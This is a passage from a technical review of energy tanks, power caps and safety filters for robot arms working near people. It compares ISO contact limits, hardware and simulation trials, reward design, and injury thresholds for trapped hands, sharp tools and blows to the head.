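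The figures don't support that conclusion well, because the two kinds of limit are based on different forces. The chest speed limit uses 140 N, the force limit for a trapped body part, at which the tissue would store only 0.39 J. The 1.6 J limit corresponds to 280 N, the limit for a short blow. The shoulders have the same mismatch. Their speed limits fit a robot with an effective mass of about 12 kg, like the arm at the bench, so the limits are easy to compare on an equal basis.

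| Body part | Energy limit for a short blow (J) | Speed limit, trapped force (m/s) | Speed limit, short-blow force (m/s) | Speed at which a 12 kg arm carries the energy limit (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest | 1.6 | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.52 |
| Back and shoulders | 2.5 | 0.37 | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| Hand | 0.52 | 0.68 | 1.35 | 0.30 |

When both calculations use the short-blow force, the tank is the stricter of the two for a 12 kg arm. It is slightly stricter for the chest and shoulders, and more than four times stricter for a free hand, because it limits all of the arm's energy to what the tissue can absorb. In their review, Zanella and colleagues criticize this as equivalent to assuming that the person can't move. They are right about a hand in open space. Over the bench, however, the arm lowers a part onto a hard surface and could trap a hand, so the strict limit is appropriate there.

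Another of Benzi and colleagues' findings is better supported. Late in the movement, the arm slowed to less than 0.37 m/s because its kinetic energy had already reached 2.5 J. At 0.37 m/s, the tool alone would need an effective mass of more than 36 kg to carry that much energy. They attribute the extra energy to the arm's posture and the movement of its other joints. The energy account includes the motion of a swinging elbow, which a speed limit at the tool would miss.

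#### Where this tank can fall short

Energy that the arm loses in a collision goes back into the tank, which keeps the sum of H and T constant. The design therefore limits the energy of each blow but not the total energy. The arm can hit someone's chest with 1.6 J, regain its allowance and do it again. It could also keep pushing a person backwards without ever emptying the tank.

To keep this account, the controller needs either a force sensor to measure the external force or an estimate of it from the joint torques. Saqib, Andrade Chavez and Charbonneau (2026), in *Adaptive PD Gains for Energy-Conscious Control in Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, list such sensing needs among the limitations of force and torque control.

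The model of the arm also has no friction. On a real arm, work done against friction would leave the tank and never return. With 5 N of friction at the tool, the arm would use up 1.6 J in 32 cm and then stop, even though it carried almost no energy. That error is safe for the person, but someone would have to keep refilling the tank.

Tightening the limit during a movement is harder than loosening it, and the simulation only loosened it. If the arm is carrying 2.5 J when the chest becomes the nearest body part, it has to lose 0.9 J at once. The controller can scale down the policy's command, but if that command doesn't brake the arm, scaling it even to zero leaves the arm coasting. Benzi and colleagues leave to future work both a proof of safety during such changes and tests on a real robot.

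### One budget for moving and pressing

*Energy budgets for coordinate invariant robot control in physical human–robot interaction* (Lachner, Allmendinger and colleagues, 2021) starts from how builders certify a shared workplace, where the two major hazards are collisions and clamping. The usual safety measures depend on the choice of coordinates. A speed limit, for example, applies to a chosen point on the arm, and a different point has a different speed. The arm's energy is the same in any coordinates. Benzi and colleagues say the method reduces the safety settings to a single energy value, but they object that it needs an accurate model of the arm's inertia, which a builder may not have.

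A related controller illustrates how one energy value can cover both hazards. Raiola, Cardenas and colleagues (2018), in *Development of a Safety and Energy Aware Impedance Controller*, limit power and total energy, which includes both the arm's kinetic energy and the energy in the controller's virtual spring. Zanella and colleagues explain that the controller keeps within the energy limit by softening the spring, and within the power limit by adding damping. For the energy limit, this amounts to multiplying the stiffness by

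λ = min(1, (E_max − H) / U)

where E_max is the budget, H the kinetic energy and U the energy that the spring would hold at full stiffness. If H alone exceeds the budget, λ is zero.

Suppose the arm has trapped a hand, and the policy has placed its target 10 cm beyond it. At a stiffness of 1,000 N/m, the arm would press with 100 N and the spring would hold 5 J. With a budget of 2 J, λ is 0.4 and the force falls to 40 N. If the policy moves the target to 20 cm, λ drops to 0.1 and the force to 20 N. The most that the arm can press with at any target distance is

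F_max = √(2 K E_max)

which is 63 N here, and 110 N at the Franka's maximum stiffness of 3,000 N/m. An energy tank that counts only motor work has no such effect. The force limit fails, however, if the policy can add a force of its own that doesn't go through the spring.

The same 2 J would let the 12 kg arm move at up to 0.58 m/s. That speed matches the short-blow limit for the chest but is almost twice the 0.30 m/s that would suit a hand on the bench.

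Hjorth and colleagues limited a real KUKA arm to 2 J and 0.5 W. While the arm was pulling on a fixed part, they opened the gripper to imitate the part breaking. The tool shot past its target, and one of the arm's links ran into a virtual wall, which pushed it back without exceeding the wall's own flow limit. Even a modest energy budget therefore left the arm enough energy to overshoot, and the wall was needed to keep it away from the worker.

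The energy budgets in Benzi and colleagues' tank and Hjorth and colleagues' controller both exclude the work of lifting the part, so neither protects anyone or anything if the part falls.

### When the tank is empty

The robot's reaction to an empty tank can cause a worse accident than the one the tank was meant to prevent. The table compares five reactions in three situations.

| Reaction | Arm holding a load | Arm pressing on a person | Legged robot |
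|---|---|---|---|
| Zero torque at every joint | Arm and load fall | Motors stop pushing, but the arm's weight may rest on the person | Collapses |
| Brakes lock the joints | Holds the load | Person stays trapped | May topple as a rigid body |
| Stiffness can't rise | Holds the load | Keeps pressing | Can keep moving, with no limit on total energy |
| Commands scaled to the energy left | Depends on whether the scaling includes gravity compensation | Depends on the rule for an arm at rest | Can't make the pushes it needs for balance |
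| Soft impedance control | Holds the load if gravity compensation is correct | Force drops | Probably too soft to stay up |

Zanella, Palli and colleagues' original tank sets the torque to zero when it runs out. If that also turns off gravity compensation, the 3 kg part releases 14.7 J in falling half a metre. The arm itself weighs 18 kg and adds another 35 J if its centre of mass drops by 20 cm, less whatever friction absorbs. A tank meant to allow 1 J would then have released almost 50 J by running out. If gravity compensation stays on, the arm doesn't fall, but it keeps moving. At 1 m/s it still has its 6 J of kinetic energy, and only friction slows it down.

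Zanella, Palli and colleagues suggest braking the joints instead when a real robot uses up its energy budget during training. Braking is better for an arm holding a load above the bench. It is a poor choice for an arm squeezing a worker's hand with 100 N, because the locked arm keeps squeezing and the worker can't push it away.

In *Towards Passive Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an empty energy tank only stops the stiffness from rising, so the arm keeps holding its load but also keeps pressing on anything in its way.

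Scaled commands seem to be a compromise, but their effect on a person whose hand is trapped depends on the formula. Benzi and colleagues' rule limits power (force times speed), which is zero for an arm at rest, so the arm may press with the full force that the policy requests even when the tank is at its floor. Huang and colleagues replace the power with a small positive number when it is close to zero. With an empty tank, their formula gives a scale factor of zero, and the arm stops pressing. Their rule is safer for the trapped hand, provided that a separate controller holds up the arm. But if the arm traps the hand while the tank still has energy, neither rule reduces the force, because pressing without moving doesn't drain the tank.

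#### Giving way after a collision

Califano, van Dijk and Roozing's protocol switches the arm to a low impedance when it detects a collision from the energy flows, even if the tank still has energy. The arm then gives way easily and presses less hard on a trapped hand. They tested the protocol on a real arm with seven joints.

Collision tests at the Technical University of Munich (TUM) are another reason to prefer an arm that gives way. According to TUM's *IROS2022 collision experiment data*, contact generally ended within 250 milliseconds under every reaction except those that stopped the robot. A short contact can still do harm, because the robot can send the object it hit away at high speed. No reaction is fast enough to reduce the first peak of force by much.

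An arm softened after a collision still has to carry its load. If gravity compensation doesn't include the 3 kg part, the part's weight makes the arm sag by 15 cm with a spring of 200 N/m, and by 29 cm with one of 100 N/m. Over a bench, that could lower the part onto the hand the arm was supposed to release. The controller should therefore keep compensating for the load after a collision, and move the target up, away from the bench, before softening the spring.

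#### Robots that can fall over

A legged robot standing perfectly still uses torque but does no mechanical work, so its tank doesn't drain. In practice, the robot keeps correcting its balance, and if the tank never regains energy, every correction permanently uses some up. Walking drains the tank faster. At the 1.75 W that the small humanoid BRUCE averaged, a 60 J tank that never refilled could be empty after 34 seconds.

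Cutting the torque at that point would be dangerous near people. A 50 kg humanoid whose centre of mass drops by 70 cm releases about 340 J, more than 100 times the 2.5 J limit for a person's shoulders. A flow limit with regular refills suits such a robot better than one fixed total.

The robot also needs a way to get down safely when its energy tank runs low. Lowering the body takes little energy from the tank because the motors are mostly braking. The controller must still allow braking torques and leave enough energy for balance on the way down. The designer should set the tank's minimum level by measuring how much energy the robot needs to sit or kneel from its least stable posture.

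## Testing the policy in situations it was not trained for

The energy budget for the bench arm comes from runs in which the bench was clear, the part weighed 3 kg and nobody touched the arm. Those runs don't show what the arm will do if a sleeve catches on the gripper or someone has raised the bench. To find out, a builder has to create such situations and run the same policy in them with and without the energy limit.

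### Setting up the test

Tests with pushes, new surfaces, new shapes and a different simulator cover much of what can change. The builder can roughly predict the effects of most of these changes, which helps in choosing how large to make them.

| Change | Example for the bench arm | Expected effect |
|---|---|---|
| Push | 20 N against the motion, over 5 cm | The motors do 1 J of extra work |
| Surface | Friction coefficient of 0.6 instead of 0.2 | Sliding the 3 kg part 30 cm takes 5.3 J instead of 1.8 J |
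| Geometry | Bench 3 cm higher than in training | At a stiffness of 1,000 N/m, the arm presses with 30 N, and the tank loses nothing while the arm is still |
| Simulator | A second physics engine | Energy use shifts, as when *ECO*'s walking policy went up to 6% over budget |

Each change should grow in steps, because a series of increasingly hard pushes shows where the robot's behaviour starts to change, which a single violent push can't show. If the tank starts with 1 J more than the task needs, the 20 N push in the table is about the smallest that will empty it by the end of the task.

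Runs with the limit on and off should use the same starting positions and the same pushes, so that any difference comes from the limit. If a builder has trained one policy with an energy constraint and another without it, testing each with the limit on and off separates the effect of training from the effect of the limit. Runs with the limit off should take place only in simulation or against a force gauge, never near a person.

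Tests should record success, contact force, power and tank level separately, because a combined score can hide a failure in any of them. In a simulated comparison in *PaCo-VLA*, a general-purpose policy called Octo stayed within the safety limits in all 144 trials but never completed the task. In another comparison of six controllers, *PaCo-VLA*'s own controller had no passivity violations in 192 trials, but about nine trials exceeded the force or torque limits. It had the highest success rate, at 32%, and the lowest safety rate.

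The number of runs limits what a builder can conclude. After n runs without a failure, the true failure rate could still, with 95% confidence, be as high as

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a policy completes three independent test runs without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is still 63%. The bound falls to 26% after ten clean runs and 1% after 300. Several of the hardware tests below consist of three to ten runs.

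### Disturbances large enough to empty the tank

The door-opening test by Zanella, Palli and colleagues, in which an empty energy tank served as an alarm, also exposed a borrowed policy to a force field absent from its training. The policy sent target joint speeds 50 times a second, and the door was in a different place in each run. The tank still kept the motors within their energy budget when the force field acted on the arm.

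This is good evidence that an energy tank works on a policy the tank's designer knows nothing about. It is weaker evidence of safety, because the researchers plotted only the average energy spent and gave no success rate or contact force for the disturbed runs. The force field can also keep adding energy to the arm after the motors have cut out.

A test on a real machine followed the robot further. Piccinelli, Meli and colleagues (2026), in *Passive Reinforcement Learning with Optimal Control for Safe Convergence in Cyber–physical Systems*, trained a policy to swing up a pole on a motorized cart and balance it. The cart weighed 150 g, the pole weighed 80 g, and the track was 40 cm long. Their controller had three parts:

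- a policy trained with a learned constraint on the tank's level
- an energy tank that cut the motor force when it ran out
- a linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a classical controller calculated from a simplified model, which took over when the pole was nearly upright

The LQR took over about 7 seconds into the run. The pole was then disturbed at about 12, 16, 20, 25 and 30 seconds, each time strongly enough that the learned policy took over again. The system recovered from the first four disturbances. The fifth was larger and emptied the tank, so the motor force went to zero and the pole swung freely without returning to its balance point. Piccinelli and colleagues count this as a safe outcome because the motor stopped adding energy. They expect the policy would have recovered the pole if the tank had received more energy, but they don't report testing this.

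The outcome is harmless for an 80 g pole, but an arm that lost its torque in the same way could drop its load on the person who pushed it. The test doesn't show how hard a push the controller can withstand, because Piccinelli and colleagues describe one run and don't give the size of the pushes.

The tank also started with a large energy budget of 312 J, based on what a conventional controller had used. Raising the pole from hanging to upright takes only about 0.17 J, so even allowing for friction, the tank left room for a lot of violent motion. The budget excluded work done under the LQR, so it didn't limit the motor's total work.

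In another simulation, the same method moved a six-joint UR5 arm to a target position. The tank's state started at 500, which corresponds to ½ × 500², or 125,000 J, more than 5,000 times the energy the bench arm carries at top speed. The tank didn't run out, but it held so much energy that this doesn't show the arm moved gently.

### The same policy with the filter on and off

A limit that changes the policy's commands on their way to the robot is often called a filter. To separate the filter's effect from that of training, Zhang, Solak and colleagues had a Franka arm get through a maze without a camera, by touching the walls. At each step, the policy chose a new target for the tool and two stiffness values. A contact force above 40 N counted as a violation and ended the run.

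One policy trained with only this force limit. Others also had an energy budget, and some had a flow limit too. In the first test, each policy ran without the filter, under the limits it had trained with. The team tested three separately trained copies of each policy for 100 episodes each. The table gives the average number of successes per 100 episodes and the total number of violations in all 300 episodes.

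| Energy limits in training | Successes per 100 episodes | Force violations | Tank violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 ± 0 | 0 | Not checked |
| 8 J | 99.3 ± 0.9 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 J | 91.3 ± 3.9 | 0 | 26 |
| 8 J and 0.7 W | 62 ± 40.1 | 0 | 7 |

The policy with no energy limit succeeded every time. With the 4 J budget, the policy emptied the tank in all 26 failed runs, so it had learned the task but not always how to stay within its budget.

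The mean of 62 and the spread in the last row fit three copies that succeeded about 6, 82 and 98 times. Two had learned the task fairly well and one had hardly learned it, so the mean describes none of them. Only seven of the 114 failures were violations, so in the other 107 the arm presumably got stuck or ran out of time. Zhang, Solak and colleagues explain that a flow limit discourages large changes in stiffness, which makes the policy overcautious and hinders its exploration of the maze. A builder who trains with a tight flow limit should therefore train several copies and test each one.

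#### How much of the improvement comes from the scoring

In the second test, the team ran all the policies under the same limits, 6 J and 0.5 W, first with the filter off and then with it on. With the filter off, the policy trained without energy limits did worst because it repeatedly exceeded the flow limit. With the filter on, that policy and the ones trained with 4 J and 8 J completed every run.

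Much of this gain in performance follows from the scoring, which counted exceeding an energy limit as a failure. The filter scales down any command that would exceed the limit, so it prevents such failures. The same policy had already succeeded in every episode when nobody checked its energy use, so the filter didn't make it better at the maze. The test does show that the filter could hold the policy to 0.5 W without making it fail, which wasn't certain beforehand.

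Contact force is a more independent measure because the filter doesn't control it directly, but the filter made no visible difference to it here. The policy trained without energy limits had no force violations in the first test, so there was nothing to improve, and the 8 J policy had two in each test. To avoid the scoring problem, a builder can let each run continue after an energy violation, log the violation, and judge success only by whether the robot finished the task.

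*PaCo-VLA* makes a similar comparison using π0.5, a large vision-language-action model. π0.5 completed 26% of 144 simulated trials both with and without a safety filter. The filter raised the number of trials within the safety limits from 126 (87.5%) to 138 (95.8%), leaving six that still broke a limit. Some of that gain may also come from the scoring, because the limits include passivity, which the filter enforces.

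#### The hardware trials

Zhang, Solak and colleagues then ran the best copy of each policy three times on a real Franka Panda, with the filter on and no further training. The clearest account of the results is in Zhang's later thesis, *Towards Safe Embodied Intelligence* (2026). The three policies trained with energy limits succeeded in all nine of their runs. The policy trained without them failed one of its three runs, when it pressed too hard at a turn in the maze.

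That failure matters because it happened while the filter was running. Zhang writes that the arm remained passive, but describes its behaviour at the turn as non-passive in a figure caption. If the main text is right, the arm pushed with excessive force while staying within its energy limits.

The trials are weaker evidence that energy-aware training prevents such failures. One of the twelve runs failed, and if every run had been equally likely to fail, there would still be a one-in-four chance that the failure fell among the three runs of that policy. The team never ran the real arm with the filter off, so the hardware trials compare training methods but don't measure the filter's effect.

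### Mazes with a new shape

Those tests used the same maze the policies had trained in. Huang and colleagues instead trained policies only in straight corridors, then tested whether they could slide a tool through a maze about 1 m long with turns of 20° to 45°, a disc-shaped section and rises of up to 4 cm. The policies had no map or camera, only the arm's own position and an estimate of the force at the wrist.

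The experiments on the real arm compared two kinds of policy, both with the same energy tank. One planned a smooth path by adjusting the weights of a movement primitive, a template that describes a whole trajectory with a few numbers. The other chose a new tool velocity at every step.

| Measure | Whole-path policy | Step-by-step policy |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 89% | 60% |
| 95th percentile of wrist force | 8.5 N | 11.2 N |
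| Time above the power cap | 2.3% | 3.1% |
| Average progress within the time limit | 0.70 | 0.76 |

The difference of 29 percentage points in success can't come from the tank, since both policies had it. It supports the view that a policy's structure has a large effect on how well it works on new shapes. Huang and colleagues don't state the number of trials, so it is hard to judge how precise the difference is. They did give the step-by-step policy extra reward terms to reduce slipping and keep it on course, so the comparison wasn't obviously unfair to it.

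They also trained the whole-path and step-by-step policies, each with and without the tank, on a simulated task of pushing a box over surfaces of varying friction. The whole-path policy with the tank learned steadily and had the lowest peak power, while the step-by-step policy without it was the least stable. This supports using a tank during training, but they did not make the same comparison in the unfamiliar maze.

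The 95th-percentile force leaves out the highest 5% of readings, which could add up to a full second in a 20-second run. The force on a free hand peaks about 4 milliseconds after contact, so a robot could hit someone hard and still have a low 95th-percentile force. Tests for work near people should therefore record the maximum force.

#### Why a cap on commands doesn't cap the measured power

Sensor noise and the gap between commanded and measured force may explain some of the time that measured power was above the cap. But even a perfect sensor would record power above the cap, because the arm's mass stores energy.

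Suppose the bench arm has a power cap of 2 W. Its motors can accelerate its 12 kg mass to 0.2 m/s in 0.12 seconds without exceeding the cap, giving it 0.24 J of kinetic energy. If a hard surface then stops the arm in 10 milliseconds, that energy leaves at an average of 24 W, twelve times the cap. The cap does not prevent this because it limits only how fast the motors add energy, and they may be adding almost none at that moment.

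The control rate adds to the problem because Huang and colleagues' controller updated its commands every 10 milliseconds, and the tool's speed can change a great deal in that time after it touches a wall. They report that the power was over the cap 2.3% of the time but not by how much, so there could have been many slight excesses or a few large ones. A builder needs to know the peak power and the energy delivered in each excess.

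#### A learned safeguard without a tank

Zhang's thesis also describes Bresa, which uses a safety critic instead of a tank. The critic checks for risk more often than the task policy issues commands, and it can hand over to a recovery policy partway through a movement. In simulation, the best trained copy succeeded in 98% of 200 runs, with two violations. On a real Franka arm, it completed all ten runs without violations, in tests that included added obstacles and random pushes from a stick.

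A learned safeguard can therefore cope with disturbances of this kind. It also finished the task, which the pole-balancing system did not do with an empty tank. However, ten runs without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of 26%, and the method does not limit the energy in a run where the critic is wrong.

### Training with a tank or an energy constraint

It seems sensible to train a policy with the energy tank that will limit the finished robot. Zanella, Palli and colleagues tested this on a simulated pendulum, a rod that a motor had to swing upright and hold there. They first trained policies with no tank and measured their task energy. They then trained new policies with a tank that started with that much energy, and ended the episode whenever the tank ran out. They trained five policies of each kind.

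Both kinds of policy reached the same return and final position error, but during training the unrestricted policies at times used almost 50 times as much energy as those with a tank. The ratio is large partly because the tank ended any episode that reached the energy budget. The difference would matter most when training on a real machine, where early exploration can be violent.

The policies trained with an energy tank finished the task with less energy than the others and moved more smoothly. They took longer to learn because the interrupted episodes disturbed their exploration. The pendulum touched nothing and nobody pushed it, so the experiment doesn't show whether these policies would still use less energy in an unfamiliar situation.

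The maze experiments give some evidence that differences in energy use between policies carry over from simulation to a real robot. On the real Franka, as in simulation, the policy trained without energy limits used up its budget fastest and the one trained with a 4 J limit used the least energy. The rates of energy use differed from those in simulation, which Zhang, Solak and colleagues attribute to friction and modelling errors.

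In Piccinelli and colleagues' simulations, the policy trained with a learned constraint used less energy than both an ordinary learned policy and a conventional controller. On the real cart, however, all three eventually used the whole 312 J, even without deliberate pushes. The motor commands were also noisy on the real cart. They attribute the noise to a poor estimate of the friction that has to be overcome to start the cart moving.

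Like Tetteh and Fleming, they warn that the Lagrangian method doesn't guarantee a policy that meets its constraint. A hard push can also take the robot into states it never visited in training, and the limit matters most in those states.

### How the filter and the policy interfere

A policy learns what effects its actions have. A filter can change those effects, so adding one may create an unfamiliar situation for a policy that trained without it. Zhang, Solak and colleagues point out that the filter is effectively part of the policy's environment, and that the same action can have different results depending on the filter's state.

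Suppose the bench arm has a flow limit of 10 W and is moving at 0.5 m/s. The most force the motors can apply in the direction of motion is then

F = P_max / v = 10 / 0.5 = 20 N

At this speed, the filter limits the force to 20 N whether the policy commands 40 N or 80 N. A policy trained without the filter may respond to the slow progress as it would to friction, by moving its target further ahead. This stretches the virtual spring and increases the commanded force, but the applied force stays at 20 N as long as the arm's speed doesn't change.

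The danger comes when contact slows the arm. At 0.1 m/s, the same flow limit allows 100 N, so the filter lets through the full 80 N that it had reduced in free motion. None of the studies tested for this directly, but a builder can do so by logging the requested and delivered forces and checking whether the requested force keeps growing while the filter is active.

Huang and colleagues describe a milder form of interference, in which the tank often intervened with the step-by-step policy and made its movements hesitant and inefficient. Their figures only partly support this, since that policy succeeded less often but made slightly more progress within the time limit.

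#### The hidden tank level

Most reinforcement learning methods assume the Markov property, which means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. A tank breaks this assumption because its level depends on all the work the motors have done since the start, and when it runs out, the same action no longer has any effect. The arm may have identical joint angles and speeds at two moments on the bench, but move only at the one where the tank still has 10 J left rather than none. If the policy can't observe the level, it can't distinguish these moments.

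Zanella, Palli and colleagues suggest two remedies. One is to include the tank level in the policy's input, which may require retuning the training. The other is to end the episode when the tank runs out, so the policy never encounters a robot that has stopped responding.

They argue that the second remedy restores the Markov property without changing the input. That seems too strong, because the episode's end still depends on an energy level the policy can't observe. A forceful movement may be the best choice when 10 J is left, but it ends the episode when only 0.1 J is left. Using both remedies would solve this problem.

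Piccinelli and colleagues included the tank level in the input, but Zhang, Solak and colleagues did not. Their task policy received the forces and torques at the wrist and the position of the tool, and their safety critic received only the forces and torques. The critic therefore had to estimate the risk of emptying the tank without a measurement of how full it was, which may help explain why the 4 J policy emptied it 26 times.

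#### A reward for emptying the tank

Ending the episode early creates another problem if the rewards are negative. Suppose the bench policy loses 1 point per step and earns 100 points for placing the part. A good run takes 200 steps and scores −100. A policy that thrashes until the tank is empty might end the episode after 20 steps and score −20. Training would then favour thrashing, which the tank is meant to prevent.

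Zanella, Palli and colleagues avoid this by requiring rewards that are never negative, so that ending early can't increase the total. This suits the pendulum, which earns reward for as long as it stays upright. In a task that ends when the robot succeeds, however, a positive reward at every step can encourage the policy to delay finishing. An alternative is a penalty for emptying the tank, which would have to be more than 80 points in the bench example.

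In the maze experiments, a policy could have learned to end the episode early through a violation, because the reward was negative in proportion to the distance from the exit and ending the episode stopped these penalties. A bonus of 1,000 for reaching the exit and a critic that steered the policy away from violations discouraged this, and the high success rates suggest that most copies didn't learn to do it. Piccinelli and colleagues also used negative rewards, but they let the episode continue after the tank ran out, so emptying it brought no benefit. A builder can check for the problem by plotting how often and how early the tank empties during training. If episodes get shorter while the return rises and the success rate doesn't, the policy may have learned to empty the tank to end the episode.

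### What each layer contributed

The enforced limits bounded the energy they count, as their equations imply. This held for a policy from another group, under forces absent from the policy's training, and on a real cart after a hard push. The limits did not help the robot finish its task, except where the scoring counted an energy violation as a failure. The robot usually could not finish the task once the tank was empty.

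Training with an energy limit made the policies use less energy, and some of that saving remained when the policies moved from simulation to the Franka arm. Lower energy use leaves more in the tank for unexpected situations and gives the filter less to correct. However, training with the limit takes longer, and a tight flow limit can produce a copy of the policy that barely works. The ability to handle new shapes came mostly from factors other than the energy limit, since Huang and colleagues' two policies differed greatly under the same tank.

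No layer reliably limited contact force. The filtered Franka arm still pressed too hard in one of its runs. *PaCo-VLA* reports a harsher test, in which a random source supplied the proposals with the full safety filter on, and only 79% of the 144 trials stayed within the safety limits. The filter guarantees passivity whatever the source of the proposals, so the other 21% presumably violated the force or torque limits.

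## Finding the harms that an energy limit misses

A robot can stay within its energy limit and still press too hard, as the filtered Franka arm apparently did in the maze. Energy and power limits also don't account for sharp edges, blows to the face or a mug of hot coffee. A builder has to look for each of these harms at the actual bench and find a safeguard for it.

### A hand with nowhere to go

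The bench arm's speed limit for a free hand is 1.35 m/s. At that speed, the arm carries about 11 J but puts only about 0.52 J into the hand's tissue. A hand lying against the bench can't recoil and may receive all 11 J. The spring model then gives a peak force of about 1,280 N instead of 280 N. The model is unreliable that far above the onset of pain, but the figure is high enough to suggest that bones could break. In *Towards Safe Robot Use with Edged or Pointed Objects*, Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues (2024) cite tests that clamped fingers from dead bodies in car windows. The fingers mostly broke at between 1,011 and 2,129 N. To keep the force on the trapped hand at 280 N, the arm would have to hit it at about 0.3 m/s.

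The ISO force limit for a trapped hand is lower, at 140 N, but Zanella and colleagues point out that the speed formula still treats the body part as free to move. For a 0.6 kg hand and a 140 N limit, the formula permits a speed of 0.68 m/s. If the hand is trapped, that speed produces about 640 N. To keep the force at 140 N, the arm can move at only 0.15 m/s, and a builder should use that speed wherever the arm could pin a hand against something.

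After the impact, the arm may keep pressing without moving, which a power cap doesn't limit. The arm can press hardest when it is almost straight. When it pushes along the line from its shoulder to its tool, the torque at the elbow equals the force times the elbow's distance from that line. An elbow joint that can produce 87 N·m of torque can therefore push with 290 N when it is 30 cm off the line, and with 1,740 N when it is 5 cm off. As the arm straightens, the force it can exert rises without limit while the tool moves ever more slowly, so a speed limit doesn't help either.

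In *Requirements for Safe Robots*, Haddadin, Albu-Schäffer and Hirzinger (2009) calculated when a 14 kg research arm pressing on a person's upper jaw could break the bone, assuming it breaks at 660 N. A rigid arm of that kind could break it if contact began up to 27 cm before the arm was straight. With the stiffness they used, 100 N/mm, reaching 660 N takes about 2.2 J. An energy tank holding 1 J would still let the arm press with about 450 N.

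One remedy for this hazard is a check that reacts when the outside torque on a joint passes 2% of the joint's maximum. In the paper's simulation, this check kept the force below 660 N. Another remedy is to keep the arm away from its fully straight pose, which, according to the paper, hardly restricts ordinary work.

### Edges, points and blades

The bench arm carries a metal part with corners. Whether a push through one of those corners hurts depends mostly on the pressure, which is the force divided by the contact area. Behrens and Pliske describe how the two kinds of limit fit together:

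F_allowed = p_max × A for a small contact area A, and F_allowed = F_max for a large one

The changeover occurs at a contact area of F_max / p_max. This is 0.7 cm² with the Mainz pressure limit of 200 N/cm² for the back of the dominant hand and the ISO force limit of 140 N for trapping. The contact areas in this table are rough examples.

| What presses on the hand | Contact area (cm²) | Allowed force (N) | Pressure at 100 N (N/cm²) |
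|---|---|---|---|
| Flat pad | 2 | 140 | 50 |
| Rounded corner of the part | 0.1 | 20 | 1,000 |
| Screwdriver tip | 0.02 | 4 | 5,000 |
| 1 cm of a knife's edge, 0.02 mm wide | 0.002 | 0.4 | 50,000 |

These are average pressures, and the peak under a real corner is higher. Zanella and colleagues write that doubling the contact area from 1 to 2 cm² lets the robot move twice as fast. On the curve that Behrens and Pliske describe, that is true only below the changeover to the force limit. For this hand, the force limit already applies at 1 cm², so doubling the area doesn't let the robot move any faster.

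In the Magdeburg tests, equipment slowly pressed a probe against the back of each volunteer's dominant hand. Pain began at 120 N on average with a blunt foam probe and at 44 N with a small metal one, even though the metal probe's edges were rounded to a 2 mm radius. The ISO force limit permits a steady 100 N, more than twice the average force at which the metal probe began to hurt.

#### Tests with unsharpened metal

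Kirschner, Micheler and colleagues note that the standards advise builders to avoid edges and corners, which is hard when a job requires a tool such as a screwdriver. To find out what such tools do to a hand, they dropped a metal wedge, a pointed corner and a thin sheet onto pig claws 351 times and onto chicken legs 117 times. The corner cut pig skin at about 500 N on average and chicken skin at about 80 N. Skin on the back of the human hand is thicker than chicken skin and within the thickness range of pig skin, so the force needed to cut it remains very uncertain.

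They then had a robot push a screwdriver at 0.1 m/s and a circuit board at 0.2 m/s into pig claws held against a wall. None of the 29 contacts with bone broke the skin, though 21 left an imprint. The robot's pose gave it an effective mass below 2 kg, so even the faster contacts carried less than 0.04 J. The trials suggest that slow, light contact with a tool is unlikely to break the skin, but they are weak evidence about the 12 kg bench arm.

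In a later study of glancing blows, *Energy-Based Injury Protection Database*, Kirschner, Huber and colleagues (2026) swung similar metal shapes at pig paws 1,080 times and recorded the energy of the whole moving mass. They saw no open skin injury up to 0.78 J with the corner, 1.10 J with the sheet and 2.68 J with the wedge. The bench arm carries 0.78 J at just 0.36 m/s.

Even that speed may be too high. The lightest pendulum with the corner carried about 0.7 J at the slowest speed tested, so the study has almost no data below its threshold. Kirschner and colleagues call for gentler tests to verify that threshold. They also found that a square hit injures at less than half the energy of a glancing one. If that ratio holds for the corner, cuts could begin below 0.4 J. They add that injury depends on energy density (energy per unit of area), so their figures apply only to contact surfaces like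 the ones they used.

#### The robot with the knife

Force and energy limits fail completely for a kitchen robot that holds a knife. According to the table, a force of about 0.4 N on 1 cm of blade reaches the pressure limit for a hand. A robot limited to that force would struggle to slice anything. Knives are useful because they cut at low force, so the controller can't set a force that is enough for an onion and too little for a finger. Protection has to come from other measures, such as a guard over the blade, a sheath whenever the robot carries the knife, and a rule that the blade stops when a hand comes near.

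### The head and neck

The ISO specification doubles the force limits for a short blow, except on the skull, forehead and face. The volunteers' results support this exception, since the limits that Behrens and Pliske derived for a blow to the forehead, temple or jaw muscle were only 1.1 to 1.4 times those for slow pressing.

The doubling does apply to the neck, so the formula oddly lets the arm hit a neck slightly faster than a chest. Zanella and colleagues averaged the permitted speeds of a simulated Franka Panda without a load over many poses, and got 0.22 m/s for the face, 0.28 m/s for the skull, 1.5 m/s for the chest and 1.6 m/s for the neck. Behrens and Pliske had no tests on the neck muscle, so they could only estimate its limits from those of the jaw muscle, at 60 N for pressing and 80 N for a blow. It would be unwise to rely on the 1.6 m/s, and safer to rule out any blow to the head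 or neck, as Behrens and Elkmann do.

#### Borrowing from car crashes

Robotics first took its measure of head injury from the car industry. The Head Injury Criterion (HIC) scores a blow by how sharply the head accelerates and for how long:

HIC = the largest value of (t₂ − t₁) × ā^2.5

where ā is the head's average acceleration between the times t₁ and t₂, as a multiple of gravity. In 2004, two research groups used it to argue for robots with springy joints. As Haddadin and colleagues recount, both had entered the acceleration in metres per second squared. Because of the power of 2.5, that mistake makes a blow look about 300 times worse.

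With the units corrected, the criterion is too lenient. Haddadin and colleagues ran their research arm into a crash-test dummy at up to 2 m/s, and every score for the head, neck and chest was in the lowest quarter of the safest band. Even an industrial robot weighing 2,350 kg, moving at 3.7 m/s, scored only 246, which corresponds to a 3.6% chance of serious injury. Car crash tests usually start at about 10 m/s, and the criterion is mainly meant to separate life-threatening injuries from others, so it barely registers a broken cheekbone. In the team's deliberately pessimistic simulations, a heavy robot could break most of the bones of the face at between 0.5 and 1 m/s.

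The criterion also misses slow pressing, because a head that a robot slowly squeezes against a wall hardly accelerates. Haddadin and colleagues therefore measured contact force and compression instead.

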